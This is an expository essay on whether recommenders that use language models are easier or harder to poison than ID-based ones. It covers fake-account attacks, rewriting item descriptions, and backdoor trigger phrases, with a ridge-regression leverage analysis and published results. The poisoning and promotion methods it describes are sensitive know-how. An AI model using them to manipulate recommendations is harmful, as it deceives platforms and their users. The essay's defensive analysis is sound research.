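# Are language-model recommenders harder or easier to poison than ID-based ones?

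## Two kinds of recommender and the ways to poison them

A recommender system decides which products, films, songs or articles an online service shows each user. It learns from records of what people bought, watched, clicked on or rated. Anyone who can open an account can add to those records, and a seller who wants more customers has a reason to add false ones. Poisoning means adding false data to the material a recommender learns from in order to change what it recommends.

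For a long time, most recommenders represented an item only by an ID number and inferred everything else about it from the people who chose it. Newer ones process the item's title or description with a language model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Because the two designs use different evidence, false data should affect them differently. A recommender that uses text has information about an item before anyone chooses it, which might make invented customers less effective at poisoning it, but the seller usually writes that text and could manipulate it.

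### Recommenders that know items by number

An ID-based recommender gives each item a vector (a list of numbers, often a few hundred long) and learns it only from who interacted with the item. The classic version is matrix factorisation, which became widely known through the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Every user $u$ has a vector $p_u$, every item $i$ has a vector $q_i$, and the predicted rating is their inner product:

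$$\hat r_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i$$

The vectors start out random. Training then goes through the known ratings and nudges the vectors to shrink the error $e_{ui} = r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui}$. A typical step for the item is

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \eta\,(e_{ui}\,p_u - \lambda\,q_i)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\lambda$ keeps the numbers from growing too large. The user's vector gets a matching step. When a user likes an item more than the model predicted, the two vectors move towards each other. Nobody has to label two films as westerns; their vectors end up close together because the same people watched both. This information, carried by patterns of who chose what, is the collaborative signal.

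The same update lets fake accounts do harm. Suppose a fake account likes a bestseller and an obscure item that the attacker wants to promote, the target item. The account's vector moves towards the bestseller's, and the target's vector moves towards the account's. With enough such accounts, the target's vector ends up near the bestseller's, and the model starts recommending the target to the bestseller's real fans. An obscure item is easy to move this way because it has few real interactions to counteract the fake ones.

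*Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) replaced the separate user vector with a sequence of the user's recent choices. Its model, SASRec, keeps a table $M$ with one learned vector per item. It looks up the items in a user's history, adds a learned vector for each position in the sequence, and passes the result through layers of self-attention, the main mechanism in modern language models. Self-attention averages over the history, weighting each past item by its relevance to the next choice. The output $F_t$ summarises the user after $t$ choices, and candidate $i$ receives the score $F_t \cdot M_i$. SASRec therefore uses each item's vector both to represent the users who chose that item and to score the item for every user.

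Both models handle new items poorly. When an item has no interactions, training never moves its vector to a useful position, so its score is close to noise. This is the cold-start problem. In *Text Is All You Need*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2023) measured it on Amazon review data by testing separately on items that did and did not appear in training. For pet supplies, SASRec placed the correct next item in its top ten 9.3% of the time when the item had appeared in training and 0.19% of the time when it had not, even though the researchers gave unseen items a shared vector learned from very rare ones. Their own text-only model, Recformer, fell from 11.9% to 4.0%. Item text therefore gives a model some useful information about new items but does not eliminate the cold-start problem.

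### Recommenders that read

Language-model recommenders vary considerably in how much they rely on text. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, divide the field into systems where a language model assists a conventional recommender and systems where the language model makes the recommendations itself. The type of system largely determines which weights a poisoning attack's false data can change.

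The smallest change is to keep a model like SASRec and replace its item table with a text encoder, a language model that turns a title or description into a vector. *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this design MoRec and compares it with the ID-based original under matched conditions. On a Microsoft news dataset, where the item text was the headline, the correct article reached the top ten in 17.7% of tests with the ID table and 18.2% with BERT as the text encoder, trained along with the rest of the model. Freezing the encoder lowered the rate to 13.9%, and adding trainable layers on top raised it only to 16.7%. Frozen encoders are still popular in industry because they take much less computation to train. An attacker's fake interactions cannot alter a frozen encoder, only the layers above it.

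UniSRec, introduced in *Towards Universal Sequence Representation Learning for Recommender Systems* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2022), also feeds BERT vectors to a sequence model, but that model is first trained on about 14 million interactions from five other Amazon categories. Fine-tuning, the further training on the data of interest, then adjusts only a small adaptor between the text vectors and the rest of the model. UniSRec therefore brings prior knowledge of both language and shopping to a new shop. One version uses only text, and another adds an ordinary ID vector to each text vector. The second version is often more accurate, but it again gives each item its own vector, which fake users can shift.

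Li and colleagues' Recformer has no item table. It writes out each item's title, brand and category as a kind of sentence, joins the sentences for the items in a user's history, and finds the candidate whose sentence has the vector most similar to that of the history. Its size does not depend on the number of items in the shop. Whatever it learns from an interaction is stored in weights that it uses for every item.

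Other systems put the whole task into words. *TALLRec* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an openly available language model, on short written questions. One record lists *The Godfather* as a film the user liked and *Star Wars* as one the user disliked, asks whether the user would enjoy *Iron Man*, and supplies the answer "No". The training method, LoRA, changes only a small set of added weights. After training on sixteen such records, the model scored 67 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. Conventional models trained on the same sixteen stayed at about 50. If a few honest records can teach the model this much, a few false ones might too, although the honest records may mostly have taught it the form of the task and little about any particular film.

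Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, have the model write the title of the next item, piece by piece. They first train it on real choices and then apply direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers, one to favour and one to reject. They prove that with the usual form of this second stage the ideal model satisfies

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

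Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before the stage, $p$ is how often item $y$ appears as the real choice for a user with history $x$, $q$ is how often it appears as the rejected answer, and $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, an item that appears twice as often in the data gets four times the weight, whether its popularity is real or manufactured. SPRec counteracts this amplification by using the model's current recommendations as the rejected answers, which lowers the weight of items it over-recommends.

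A prompt may contain little item text. P5, introduced by Geng, Liu and colleagues (2022) in *Recommendation as Language Processing (RLP)*, turns rating prediction, next-item prediction and several other tasks into sentences, but an item can appear in those sentences as "item_7391". The model splits this name into fragments such as "73" and "91", which don't describe the product. With such prompts, P5 has little more information about items than an ID-based recommender, even though it is a language model.

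Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *CoLLM* that text alone is not enough, since two items with near-identical descriptions can have quite different buyers. To combine text with interaction data, they train a conventional model such as matrix factorisation, convert its user and item vectors into a form the language model can take as input, and insert them into the prompt next to the item titles. An attack that shifts the conventional model's vectors will therefore also change part of the prompt.

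The last family gives each item a semantic ID, a short code computed from its content. TIGER, a 2023 system built largely at Google, computes the code by encoding the item's text as a vector and rounding that vector in stages. At each stage, it picks the nearest entry in a small codebook and passes the remainder to the next codebook. Items with similar text tend to share the first parts of their codes. A sequence model reads the codes in a user's history and generates the next item's code one token at a time. OneRec, built at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, brought this kind of generation into commercial use. Item text affects such a system mainly through the codes, and the system learns which code follows which from users' interactions.

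### Where false data gets in

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write poisoning as one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_{D_M}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\Theta^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} L_{\text{rec}}(D, D_M; \Theta)$$

The platform trains as usual on its real data $D$ and the attacker's data $D_M$, producing weights $\Theta^*$. The attacker chooses $D_M$ so that these weights serve the attacker's goal, measured by $L_{\text{attack}}$. The attacker may want to promote an item, bury a competitor's, or make the service worse for everyone; promotion matters most here. In practice the attacker has limited money, wants to avoid detection, and seldom knows the platform's model or data, so many attackers choose $D_M$ using a stand-in model.

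False data can enter training in three ways. The oldest is through fake interactions, also known as shilling or profile injection, in which invented accounts click, buy or rate items. Fake interactions can reach every recommender described above. In a *random attack*, each fake account interacts with the target item and with randomly chosen items. The random items make the account's history look ordinary, but they don't tie the target to any particular audience. In a *bandwagon attack*, the fake accounts interact with the target and with popular items. Many real users have also interacted with those popular items, so the model learns to associate the target with the tastes of a large crowd.

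A seller can also poison a recommender by manipulating an item's title or description before the platform trains the model, which then learns from both real customers' behaviour and the altered text. In one variant, the backdoor attack, the attacker puts a trigger phrase in the item text used for training, so that the trained model favours any item containing the phrase, whatever the user likes.

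The third is the fine-tuning records, the written questions and answers used to train a system like TALLRec. Normally the platform generates them from its interaction logs, so a fake account can alter them indirectly, through its clicks. Someone who can tamper with the dataset itself, for example because the platform downloaded it from a public source, can also write records that no sequence of clicks would produce.

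Changing an item's text after training is a different kind of attack from poisoning the training data, though the literature often calls it poisoning too. The model's weights stay the same, and the seller only gives the finished model a more attractive input. *ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes its attack as poisoning, but its formula trains the model on clean data and rewrites the target item's description afterwards. The distinction is less clear on a live platform, where the model is retrained regularly and will eventually learn from the rewritten text. It still matters when interpreting experiments, because an attack on a finished model doesn't show how false training data would affect it.

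The table sets out what each approach can change.

| Recommender | What fake interactions can change | What the target's text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, SASRec | The target's own vector and those of items near it | Nothing |
| MoRec, frozen encoder | Layers that all items share | The target's vector |
| MoRec, trained encoder; Recformer | The language model itself | The target's vector |
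| UniSRec with IDs | The target's ID vector and the shared adaptor | The text half of the target's vector |
| TALLRec, SPRec | The fine-tuned weights | The words in the prompt or in the answer |
| P5 with item numbers | The model and its number fragments | Little or nothing |
| CoLLM | The target's collaborative vector and the fine-tuned weights | The title in the prompt |
| TIGER, OneRec | Which codes follow which | The target's code, once the platform recomputes it |

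The middle column gives the main reason to expect text-based models to resist fake users. In SASRec, the target item has its own vector, and an attacker's fake records compete only with those of the item's few honest customers to determine it. In a text-only model, the attacker has to move weights that millions of honest interactions also shape. A single record's leverage, meaning how far it moves the prediction at its own point, is usually smaller when many other records bear on the same weights. But because the weights are shared, a false association learned about one item could also carry over to everything described in similar words.

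### Measuring an attack

The usual measure of an attack's success is exposure, the share of users whose recommendation list contains the target item. For lists of length $K$, researchers call this the hit ratio at $K$, but they use the same name for a measure of accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' hit ratio of 18.2%, for example, is the share of cases in which the model's list included the article the user read next, so higher is better. In an attack experiment, a hit means that the list contains the attacker's item, and a high ratio is bad for the platform.

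The budget is how much the attacker may add or change. For fake users, it is normally their number as a share of all users. This makes datasets of different sizes easy to compare but doesn't show how much work the attack takes. A budget of 0.1% is 22 accounts in the Amazon Beauty dataset as Geng and colleagues prepared it, which has 22,363 users, and 100,000 accounts on a platform with 100 million users. Wang and colleagues, in their study of rewritten descriptions, regard even 0.1% as impractically expensive, which is plausible for a very large platform but much less so for a small shop. The share also leaves out how many interactions each account must make and how genuine it has to look, both of which affect what an account costs.

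Lift is the change in exposure that an attack causes, and it can be relative or absolute. Suppose a service has 100,000 users and the target item appears in the lists of 2 of them, an exposure of 0.002%. If the attack raises that to 10 users, or 0.010%, exposure rises fivefold, but only eight more people see the item. If an attack raises another item's exposure from 4% to 6%, the relative lift is only 1.5, but 2,000 more people see the item.

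The Beauty dataset has 12,101 items, so a recommender that filled lists of 50 at random would show any given item to about 0.4% of users. Even after its fivefold rise, the target in the first example is shown to only about one-fortieth as many users.

Relative lift is a particular problem when comparing the two kinds of recommender. Attack experiments often target items that almost nobody sees, and dividing by a number near zero can turn a small gain into a huge multiple. The two systems may also start from different levels of exposure. If a text-based model already shows a new item to a few users because its description fits, while an ID-based model shows it to none, the same absolute gain will look much larger for the ID-based model. A comparison needs exposure before and after the attack for both systems, not just the ratio.

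### What "more robust" can mean

Even with good measurements, the claim that one recommender is more robust than another is incomplete without a description of what the attacker is allowed to do. It could mean that the recommender suffers less damage from an equal attack budget through a single entry point, such as 100 fake accounts against each system. It could also mean less damage for the same amount of money, which requires pricing accounts and text edits, or less damage when the attacker can choose the most effective entry point against each system.

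These can give different answers. As an invented example, suppose 100 fake accounts raise the target's exposure by 2 percentage points on an ID-based recommender and by 0.5 points on a language-model recommender, and that the increase is proportional to the number of accounts. Suppose also that rewriting the target's description costs as much as one fake account, and raises exposure by 1 point on the language-model recommender but not at all on the ID-based one.

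The language-model recommender is four times as robust as the ID-based one if we count only attacks with fake accounts. But an attacker with a budget equal to the price of one account can do 1 point of damage to the language-model recommender by rewriting a description, compared with 0.02 points to the ID-based one. If the budget covers 100 accounts and the attacker can choose either method, the ID-based recommender suffers more, losing 2 points compared with 1 for the language-model recommender. If a better rewrite did 3 points of damage instead of 1, the language-model recommender would suffer more at both budgets, even though it would still be four times as hard to move with fake accounts.

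An experiment that varies the number of fake users but keeps the item text fixed can therefore establish robustness only in the equal-budget sense. Deciding which design would make a platform safer also requires knowing how much an attacker can achieve by changing text on the same system, against the same target, and what resources each method requires.

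## What a simple linear model predicts

Ridge regression, a simple way to fit a model to data, lets us calculate how much less fake accounts should move a text-based recommender than an ID-based one. The model below is only an illustration, because no platform recommends products this way and the model ignores differences between users' tastes. But a single formula covers both kinds of recommender.

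### One formula for both designs

Each training record $j$ has a feature vector $x_j$, which describes an item, and an outcome $y_j$, say 1 if the user liked the item and 0 if not. The model scores an item with features $x$ as $w \cdot x$. Training chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_j (y_j - w \cdot x_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives $Aw = b$, where $A = \sum_j x_j x_j^\top + \lambda I$ and $b = \sum_j y_j x_j$.

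An attacker now adds $k$ identical fake records. Each has the target item's feature vector $t$ and the outcome $v$ that the attacker wants the model to predict. Write $s$ for the target's score before the attack and $s'$ for its score afterwards. The fake records add $k\,t t^\top$ to $A$ and $k v\,t$ to $b$, so the new weights $w'$ satisfy

$$A w' + k s' t = b + k v\, t$$

Subtracting $Aw = b$ and multiplying by $A^{-1}$ gives the change in the weights:

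$$w' - w = k\,(v - s')\,A^{-1} t$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with $t$, and writing $h = t^\top A^{-1} t$, gives $s' - s = kh\,(v - s')$. Solving for $s'$:

$$s' - s = \frac{kh}{1 + kh}\,(v - s)$$

The fake records therefore close a fraction $kh/(1+kh)$ of the gap between the old score and the one the attacker wants. Here $h$ is the leverage of $t$, and it depends only on the honest data and $\lambda$. The fake records close half the gap when $k = 1/h$, and each fake record closes less of it than the one before. If the penalty pulls the weights towards pretrained values instead of zero, the old score changes but the fraction stays the same.

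The two designs use different features. Conventional recommenders start from one-hot vectors, as *Language Representations Can be What Recommenders Need* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out. Each vector has a 1 in the item's own position and 0 everywhere else. No two items share a feature, so $A$ is diagonal, and an item with $n$ honest records has leverage $h = 1/(n+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, ten fake records on a new item close 10/11 of the gap, or 91%. On an item with five honest records, ten fakes close 62.5%.

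In the text-based version, $x$ is the vector of $d$ numbers that a frozen text encoder produces from the item's description, and all items share the same $d$ weights. Adding up the leverages of all $N$ training records gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j^\top A^{-1} x_j = \operatorname{tr}\Big(A^{-1} \sum_j x_j x_j^\top\Big) \le d$$

*Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves a version of this identity in which the leverages sum to the effective number of parameters, a count that gives less than full weight to directions the penalty shrinks. This sum is at most $d$, so the average leverage is at most $d/N$. With 256 features and 100,000 records, the average is at most 0.00256, and ten fake records at that leverage close about 2.5% of the gap.

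The same limit applies to the ID-based model, but there $d$ is the number of items. A shop with 10,000 items and 100,000 records could have an average leverage of nearly 0.1, about 40 times as high.

A new item whose description resembles few others has much higher leverage than the average item. If its leverage is 0.05, ten fakes close 33% of the gap.

| Target item | Leverage $h$ | Gap closed by 10 fakes | Fakes needed to close half |
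|---|---|---|---|
| ID-based, no honest records | 1 | 91% | 1 |
| ID-based, 5 honest records | 0.167 | 62.5% | 6 |
| ID-based, 100 honest records | 0.0099 | 9% | 101 |
| Text-based, average leverage | 0.00256 | 2.5% | 391 |
| Text-based, unusual description | 0.05 | 33% | 20 |

If every text vector has length 1 and both models use the same $\lambda$, an individual item with $n$ honest records has a leverage of exactly $1/(n+\lambda)$ in the ID-based model and at most that in the text-based one. The two are equal only if the item's text vector doesn't overlap with any other item's, because every related item adds to $A$ and lowers $h$. So in this model text never makes fake accounts more effective, and it protects the target most when the target has few customers and an ordinary description. In practice a platform would tune $\lambda$ separately for each design, which weakens this guarantee.

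The formula applies equally to fake and honest customers. If ten real people love a new product, an ID-based model moves 91% of the way to their opinion, and a text-based model with average leverage moves 2.5% of the way. The text-based model is less affected by fake praise because it is slow to learn that any item is better than its description suggests. This slowness may partly explain why adding ID vectors to UniSRec often makes it more accurate.

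Sheng and colleagues found that a linear model of text works well as a recommender. They trained a single linear map on the vectors that frozen language models produce from item titles, using a different training objective from ridge regression. On Amazon film and television data, the version using Llama2-7B placed 10.3% of the items that users went on to choose in its top 20, compared with 8.5% for LightGCN, a strong ID-based recommender. The linear map also did better on video games (12.5% to 10.1%) but worse on books (6.6% to 7.2%). With vectors from BERT, an older language model, it placed only 4.2% on the film and television data.

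### What follows from sharing weights

The protection depends on how many weights the platform trains. At a fixed $\lambda$, adding features can only raise an item's leverage. Vectors taken directly from Llama2-7B have 4,096 numbers, which raises the limit on average leverage to 0.041 with 100,000 records. At that leverage, ten fakes would close 29% of the gap. If the platform trains the whole encoder, there are more weights than records, and the limit $d/N$ is no longer informative. Leverage may still be low, because the effective number of parameters can be far smaller than the actual number, but this argument no longer guarantees it.

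Adding IDs back removes the protection for new items. *AlphaFuse* (2025) describes a recommender that learns an ID vector for each item in directions that the text vectors leave unused. The equivalent in ridge regression is to append a one-hot vector to each item's text vector. A new item's leverage is then its text leverage plus $1/\lambda$. This total is more than 1 when $\lambda = 1$, so ten fakes again close at least 91% of the gap. A larger penalty on the ID part would reduce the fakes' effect, but the model would also learn less from real customers.

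Evidence from language models only partly supports the idea that training fewer weights is safer. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, using a theory that also treats the network as approximately linear in its weights. LoRA was more resistant to backdoors but more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which only aims to make the model worse. Promoting a particular item is closer to a backdoor, since both have a specific goal, but the result for untargeted poisoning shows that training fewer weights doesn't always make a model more robust.

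Raising $\lambda$ for every weight is another possible defence. In the regression model of *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), a larger $\lambda$ reduces the effect of poisoned data, but changing the poisoned share has a far larger effect.

Shared weights also cause spillover. From the change in the weights above, the score of any other item with features $z$ moves by

$$\frac{k g}{1 + kh}\,(v - s), \qquad g = z^\top A^{-1} t$$

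*Fast Low-Rank Tensor Decomposition by Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (2021) calls $g$ the cross ridge leverage score. For one-hot vectors, $g$ is zero, so fakes on one item don't change the other items' scores. Real matrix factorisation has some spillover, because items also interact through the user vectors. For text vectors, $g$ is large when two descriptions are similar. If $g$ is 80% of $h$, the second item's score rises 80% as much as the target's.

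Spillover can work for or against the attacker. A seller with a range of similar products can promote them all with one set of fake accounts. The accounts could avoid the target and praise only similar items, which would make the scheme harder to trace. But spillover also raises the scores of rivals with similar descriptions, which offsets part of the target's gain over them.

Honest data does not always reduce spillover. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, use a ridge model with two features to explain why clean data sometimes made poisoned fine-tuning data more effective in their experiments. One feature stands for the kind of task and the other for a trigger, such as a name in the prompt. Every poisoned record has both features, clean records have only the task, and the question is how the model responds to the trigger alone. The answer, as a fraction of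 the behaviour that the poison demonstrates, is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, and $a$ and $c$ are the strengths of the penalty on the task and the trigger. This is the spillover formula above, applied to their two features. With 5,000 poisoned records and their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, increasing the number of closely matched clean records from zero to 100,000 raises the response to the trigger alone from 3% to 76%. It also lowers the effect on inputs that look exactly like the poisoned records from 99% to 77%.

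Clean data therefore weakens the poison where the attacker placed it but strengthens it elsewhere. The clean records show that the task alone doesn't produce the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. In a shop, the trigger could be an unusual phrase in the descriptions of items that fake accounts praise. Honest reviews of similar items without the phrase would help the model associate the praise with the phrase itself.

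The most important consequence of using text needs no fake accounts at all. If a seller rewrites a description so that its vector changes from $t$ to $t'$, the score changes by

$$w \cdot (t' - t)$$

In an ID-based model, editing an item's description doesn't change its one-hot vector, so the item's score doesn't change either. In the text-based model, an edit that closes a tenth of the gap has as much effect as 44 fake accounts at average leverage.

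Text-based models resist fake accounts and are vulnerable to text edits for the same reason. A score depends on weights and features. In an ID-based model, the platform assigns the features and a few customers determine each item's weight, so an attacker targets the weight. In a text-based model, thousands of honest customers determine the weights, and the seller writes the text that produces the features. More honest data makes these weights harder to shift, but it also makes them a more reliable guide for the seller to which words raise a score. With ten times as many records, the limit on average leverage falls by a factor of ten, while the effect of a given edit stays about the same once the weights have settled.

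Robustness to random changes in text is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate ones. Sheng and colleagues added five to ten random letters to item titles and found that the share of chosen items in the top 20 fell only from 10.3% to 9.5% on films and from 12.5% to 12.1% on games. But in a space of 256 dimensions, a random change is mostly at right angles to $w$ and barely affects the score. A change of the same size along $w$ would move the score about 16 times as far as a typical random one. Sellers will fall short of that because real wording can't produce every possible vector, but they have a strong incentive to find the wording that raises the score most.

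The seller's text also affects leverage. A description unlike any other could raise $h$ from 0.00256 to 0.05, and ten fake accounts would then close 33% of the gap instead of 2.5%. But unusual wording may lack the features that customers reward, so the item could start from a lower score.

### Which algorithms resist fake ratings

The best-known theoretical result on this subject predates language-model recommenders. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Van Roy and Yan (2009) studied systems that predict a user's ratings from other people's. They call an algorithm linear, in a sense unrelated to linear regression, if training on two datasets together gives a weighted average of the probability distributions it would learn from each one separately. If a fraction $r$ of the accounts are fake, a linear algorithm's predictions follow a weighted average of the distribution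 it would have learned from honest users, with weight $1-r$, and the one it would have learned from the fakes, with weight $r$.

Their theorem limits the average distortion over a user's first $n$ ratings:

$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Distortion here is the difference between the predictions with and without the fake data, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. The proof uses the fact that, for any sequence of ratings, the mixture's probability is at least $1-r$ times the honest one. The logarithm of the honest probability divided by the mixture's is therefore at most $\ln(1/(1-r))$. The divergence over the whole sequence has the same limit, and it equals the sum of the expected divergences at each of the $n$ predictions.

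As a user rates more items, they more clearly resemble the honest accounts than the fake ones, so the fake part of the mixture gets less weight. If 10% of the data is false and a user has rated 22 items, the theorem implies that the chance of correctly predicting whether the user likes an item falls by at most five percentage points on average. This holds even if the attackers know the algorithm and all the honest data.

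Nearest-neighbour algorithms, which base predictions on the few users most similar to a given user, have no such protection. Van Roy and Yan construct an example in which half the profiles are fake, and each fake profile copies an honest one but fills in its missing ratings incorrectly. However many items a new user rates, the fake profiles match as well as the honest ones, and the root-mean-square error they cause stays at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. An average over ten neighbours gives each of them a leverage of about a tenth, no matter how many honest users the system has.

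They also tested the theory on Netflix ratings of 500 films, using 4,000 honest users for training and 1,000 for testing. They added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles, which made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training accounts. Each fake gave top marks to the same 250 films and rated the others realistically. Kernel density estimation, a linear algorithm, stayed below the theoretical limit throughout, as did naive Bayes, which behaves like a linear algorithm given enough data. The nearest-neighbour method exceeded the limit by a wide margin. It also made the least accurate predictions for users with long histories, so the other two methods were not robust because they ignored the data.

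The theorem limits the average distortion across items, but Van Roy and Yan state that it offers no guarantee for any single item. Suppose one honest user in a thousand would like an item, and fake accounts that all like it make up 1% of the data. For a user with no history, a linear algorithm's estimate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, an elevenfold increase that the theorem permits. Van Roy and Yan also report, from a preliminary investigation, that the same limit applies to some algorithms that use product features. But their theorem covers only false ratings, so it doesn't apply to a seller who changes the features.

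### What the linear picture leaves out

High leverage over an item's score doesn't guarantee that users will see the item, because it appears only if its score is high enough to make the recommendation list. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the attacker's fake records all have the value 1. An ID-based model gives a score of 0.1 to an obscure item with five honest records. Ten fakes raise that to 0.66, which is still too low for the list. A popular item with 100 honest records starts at 0.79, and the same ten fakes raise it only to 0.81, but that is enough to put it on the list.

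Experiments on ID-based recommenders disagree about which items are easier to promote. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) found that items with few clicks were much harder to promote, perhaps because their vectors start further from those of ordinary users. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports the reverse for nearest-neighbour systems. With 1% fake users on the FilmTrust dataset, exposure rose about 15-fold for randomly chosen targets and 827-fold for items with few ratings. These figures exaggerate the contrast because they measure increases relative to very low starting points. The two experiments also used different kinds of recommender, so both findings could be correct.

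Most modern recommenders are nonlinear, and training changes their features as well as their weights, but the formula seems to keep the same form in at least one nonlinear setting. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) analyses kernel ridge regression, which replaces the inner product of two feature vectors with a more flexible measure of similarity and serves as a model of very wide neural networks. When $m$ near-identical poisoned records dominate the change at the point of interest, their effect is proportional to $m/(c + \kappa m)$, where $c$ grows with the penalty and $\kappa$ is the similarity of a poisoned record to itself. This has the same form as $kh/(1+kh)$, so the effect grows in proportion to the number of fakes at first and then levels off.

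But an attack that works well against a linear model may work poorly against a nonlinear one. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) compared an attack designed for a neural recommender with several older ones, including one designed for matrix factorisation. With 5% fake users and unpopular targets, the new attack reached an exposure of 2.1%, about six times that of the best alternative. An experiment that uses only the older attacks could make a neural recommender look safer than it is.

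The attacker in the ridge model is also unimaginative, repeating the same record $k$ times. Fakes on a different item, with features $u$, move the target's score by

$$\frac{k\,(t^\top A^{-1} u)}{1 + k\,(u^\top A^{-1} u)}\,(v - w \cdot u)$$

This can exceed the effect of fakes on the target itself if the model currently gives $u$ a low score, because a surprising record changes the weights more. An attacker could also mix several kinds of record to avoid the diminishing returns from repeating one. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) derives the gradients needed to optimise both the features and the outcomes of poisoned records in linear and ridge regression. Someone attacking a shop has less freedom because every fake interaction has to involve an item on sale, but a seller can create new listings.

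An attacker can combine fake accounts with text edits. In the ridge model, a seller who rewrites the description and then adds fake accounts gets the full effect of the edit, and the accounts close part of the remaining gap. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) found that adding fake histories increased the effect of text edits in practice. The increase was modest with random or bandwagon profiles and larger with profiles that the attackers designed using a stand-in model.

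## Experiments with fake users on text-based recommenders

The linear model predicts that fake accounts will usually change a text-based recommender's output less than an ID-based one's. Researchers have tried such accounts on several text-based recommenders, and many of the attacks barely changed how often the target appeared. But some of the same attacks also barely work on ID-based recommenders, so these results are weak evidence for the prediction without a figure for what fake accounts normally achieve.

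### What fake users achieve against ID-based recommenders

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, attacked SASRec on Amazon data for beauty products, sports equipment and toys. They added fake accounts equal to 1% of the real users, gave each one as many interactions as the average customer, and promoted a single item from the least popular group. The simulated attacker could see a tenth of the real interactions and trained a stand-in copy of SASRec on them, but had no access to the platform's model. The table gives the share of real users who had the promoted item in their top ten recommendations.

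| Attack on SASRec | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Random | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Bandwagon | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| GTA | 0.47% | 0.87% | 1.13% |
| CLeaR | 3.51% | 2.98% | 2.26% |
| SSL-attack | 2.45% | 2.87% | 4.30% |
| DDSP | 4.29% | 5.94% | 4.66% |

The random and bandwagon attacks follow fixed rules. The other four use trained models to design the fake histories. Zhao and colleagues propose one of these four, DDSP. On the Beauty data, a bandwagon attack with 224 accounts got the target recommended to about 7 of the 22,363 real users, fewer than the 18 or so who would see it if the recommender filled its lists at random. DDSP reached about 960 with the same number of accounts.

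Zhao and colleagues' analysis of training helps explain the gap. As in matrix factorisation, training on a fake user's choice of the target moves the target's vector towards $e_u$, the vector that summarises the fake user's history. For a real user with history vector $e_v$, each such step changes the target's score by

$$\alpha\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,(e_v\cdot e_u)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\Delta$ is the margin by which the model already prefers the target to a rejected item, and $\sigma$ converts that margin to a number between 0 and 1. The last factor measures how closely the fake history resembles the real one. A history of random items does not closely resemble any particular user's, so random fakes push the target weakly in many directions. The ridge model does not include differences in taste, so it omits this effect and probably overstates what crude fakes can do.

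DDSP has the stand-in model write each history item by item, so that the sequence looks like something a customer might choose. It also trains the stand-in to minimise

$$\sum_u \sum_{i\in\Gamma_u} (\hat y_{ui}-\hat y_{ut})^2$$

where $\Gamma_u$ is the list that user $u$ would normally receive and $\hat y_{ut}$ is the target's score. This draws the target level with items the user already likes. Earlier attacks tried to push the target past those items, which lowered their scores and made the recommender noticeably worse. A bonus for variety keeps the target from filling up the fake histories and pairs it with more products.

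The attack made SASRec somewhat less accurate. On Beauty, the share of tests in which the user's real next choice reached the top ten fell from 7.70% to 7.32%. But the ineffective random attack lowered it to 7.30%, so a drop in accuracy does not reliably show whether an attack has promoted anything.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the attacks on CL4SRec, another ID-based sequential recommender, whose training includes an extra contrastive objective. DDSP's exposure on Beauty fell from 4.29% to 3.17%, and CLeaR's fell by nine-tenths, from 3.51% to 0.34%. If fake users designed with an ID-based stand-in fail on a text-based recommender, the cause may therefore be the mismatch between the two models rather than the text.

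Crude attacks do work in some settings. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5% fake users to much smaller Amazon datasets to promote ten randomly chosen items. Against NMF, a form of matrix factorisation, the random attack gave the items an average exposure of 10.0% on books and 1.2% on car products. Their own attack, Agent4SR, reached 18.9% and 6.2%. As a share of users, they added five times as many fake accounts as Zhao and colleagues, although this came to only 172 accounts on the books data. They also did not choose the targets for their obscurity.

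Attacks on ID-based recommenders therefore reach anywhere from almost no users to nearly a fifth of them, depending on the attack method, the target and the budget. A test on a text-based recommender can show that the text made a difference only if all three are the same as in the ID-based test.

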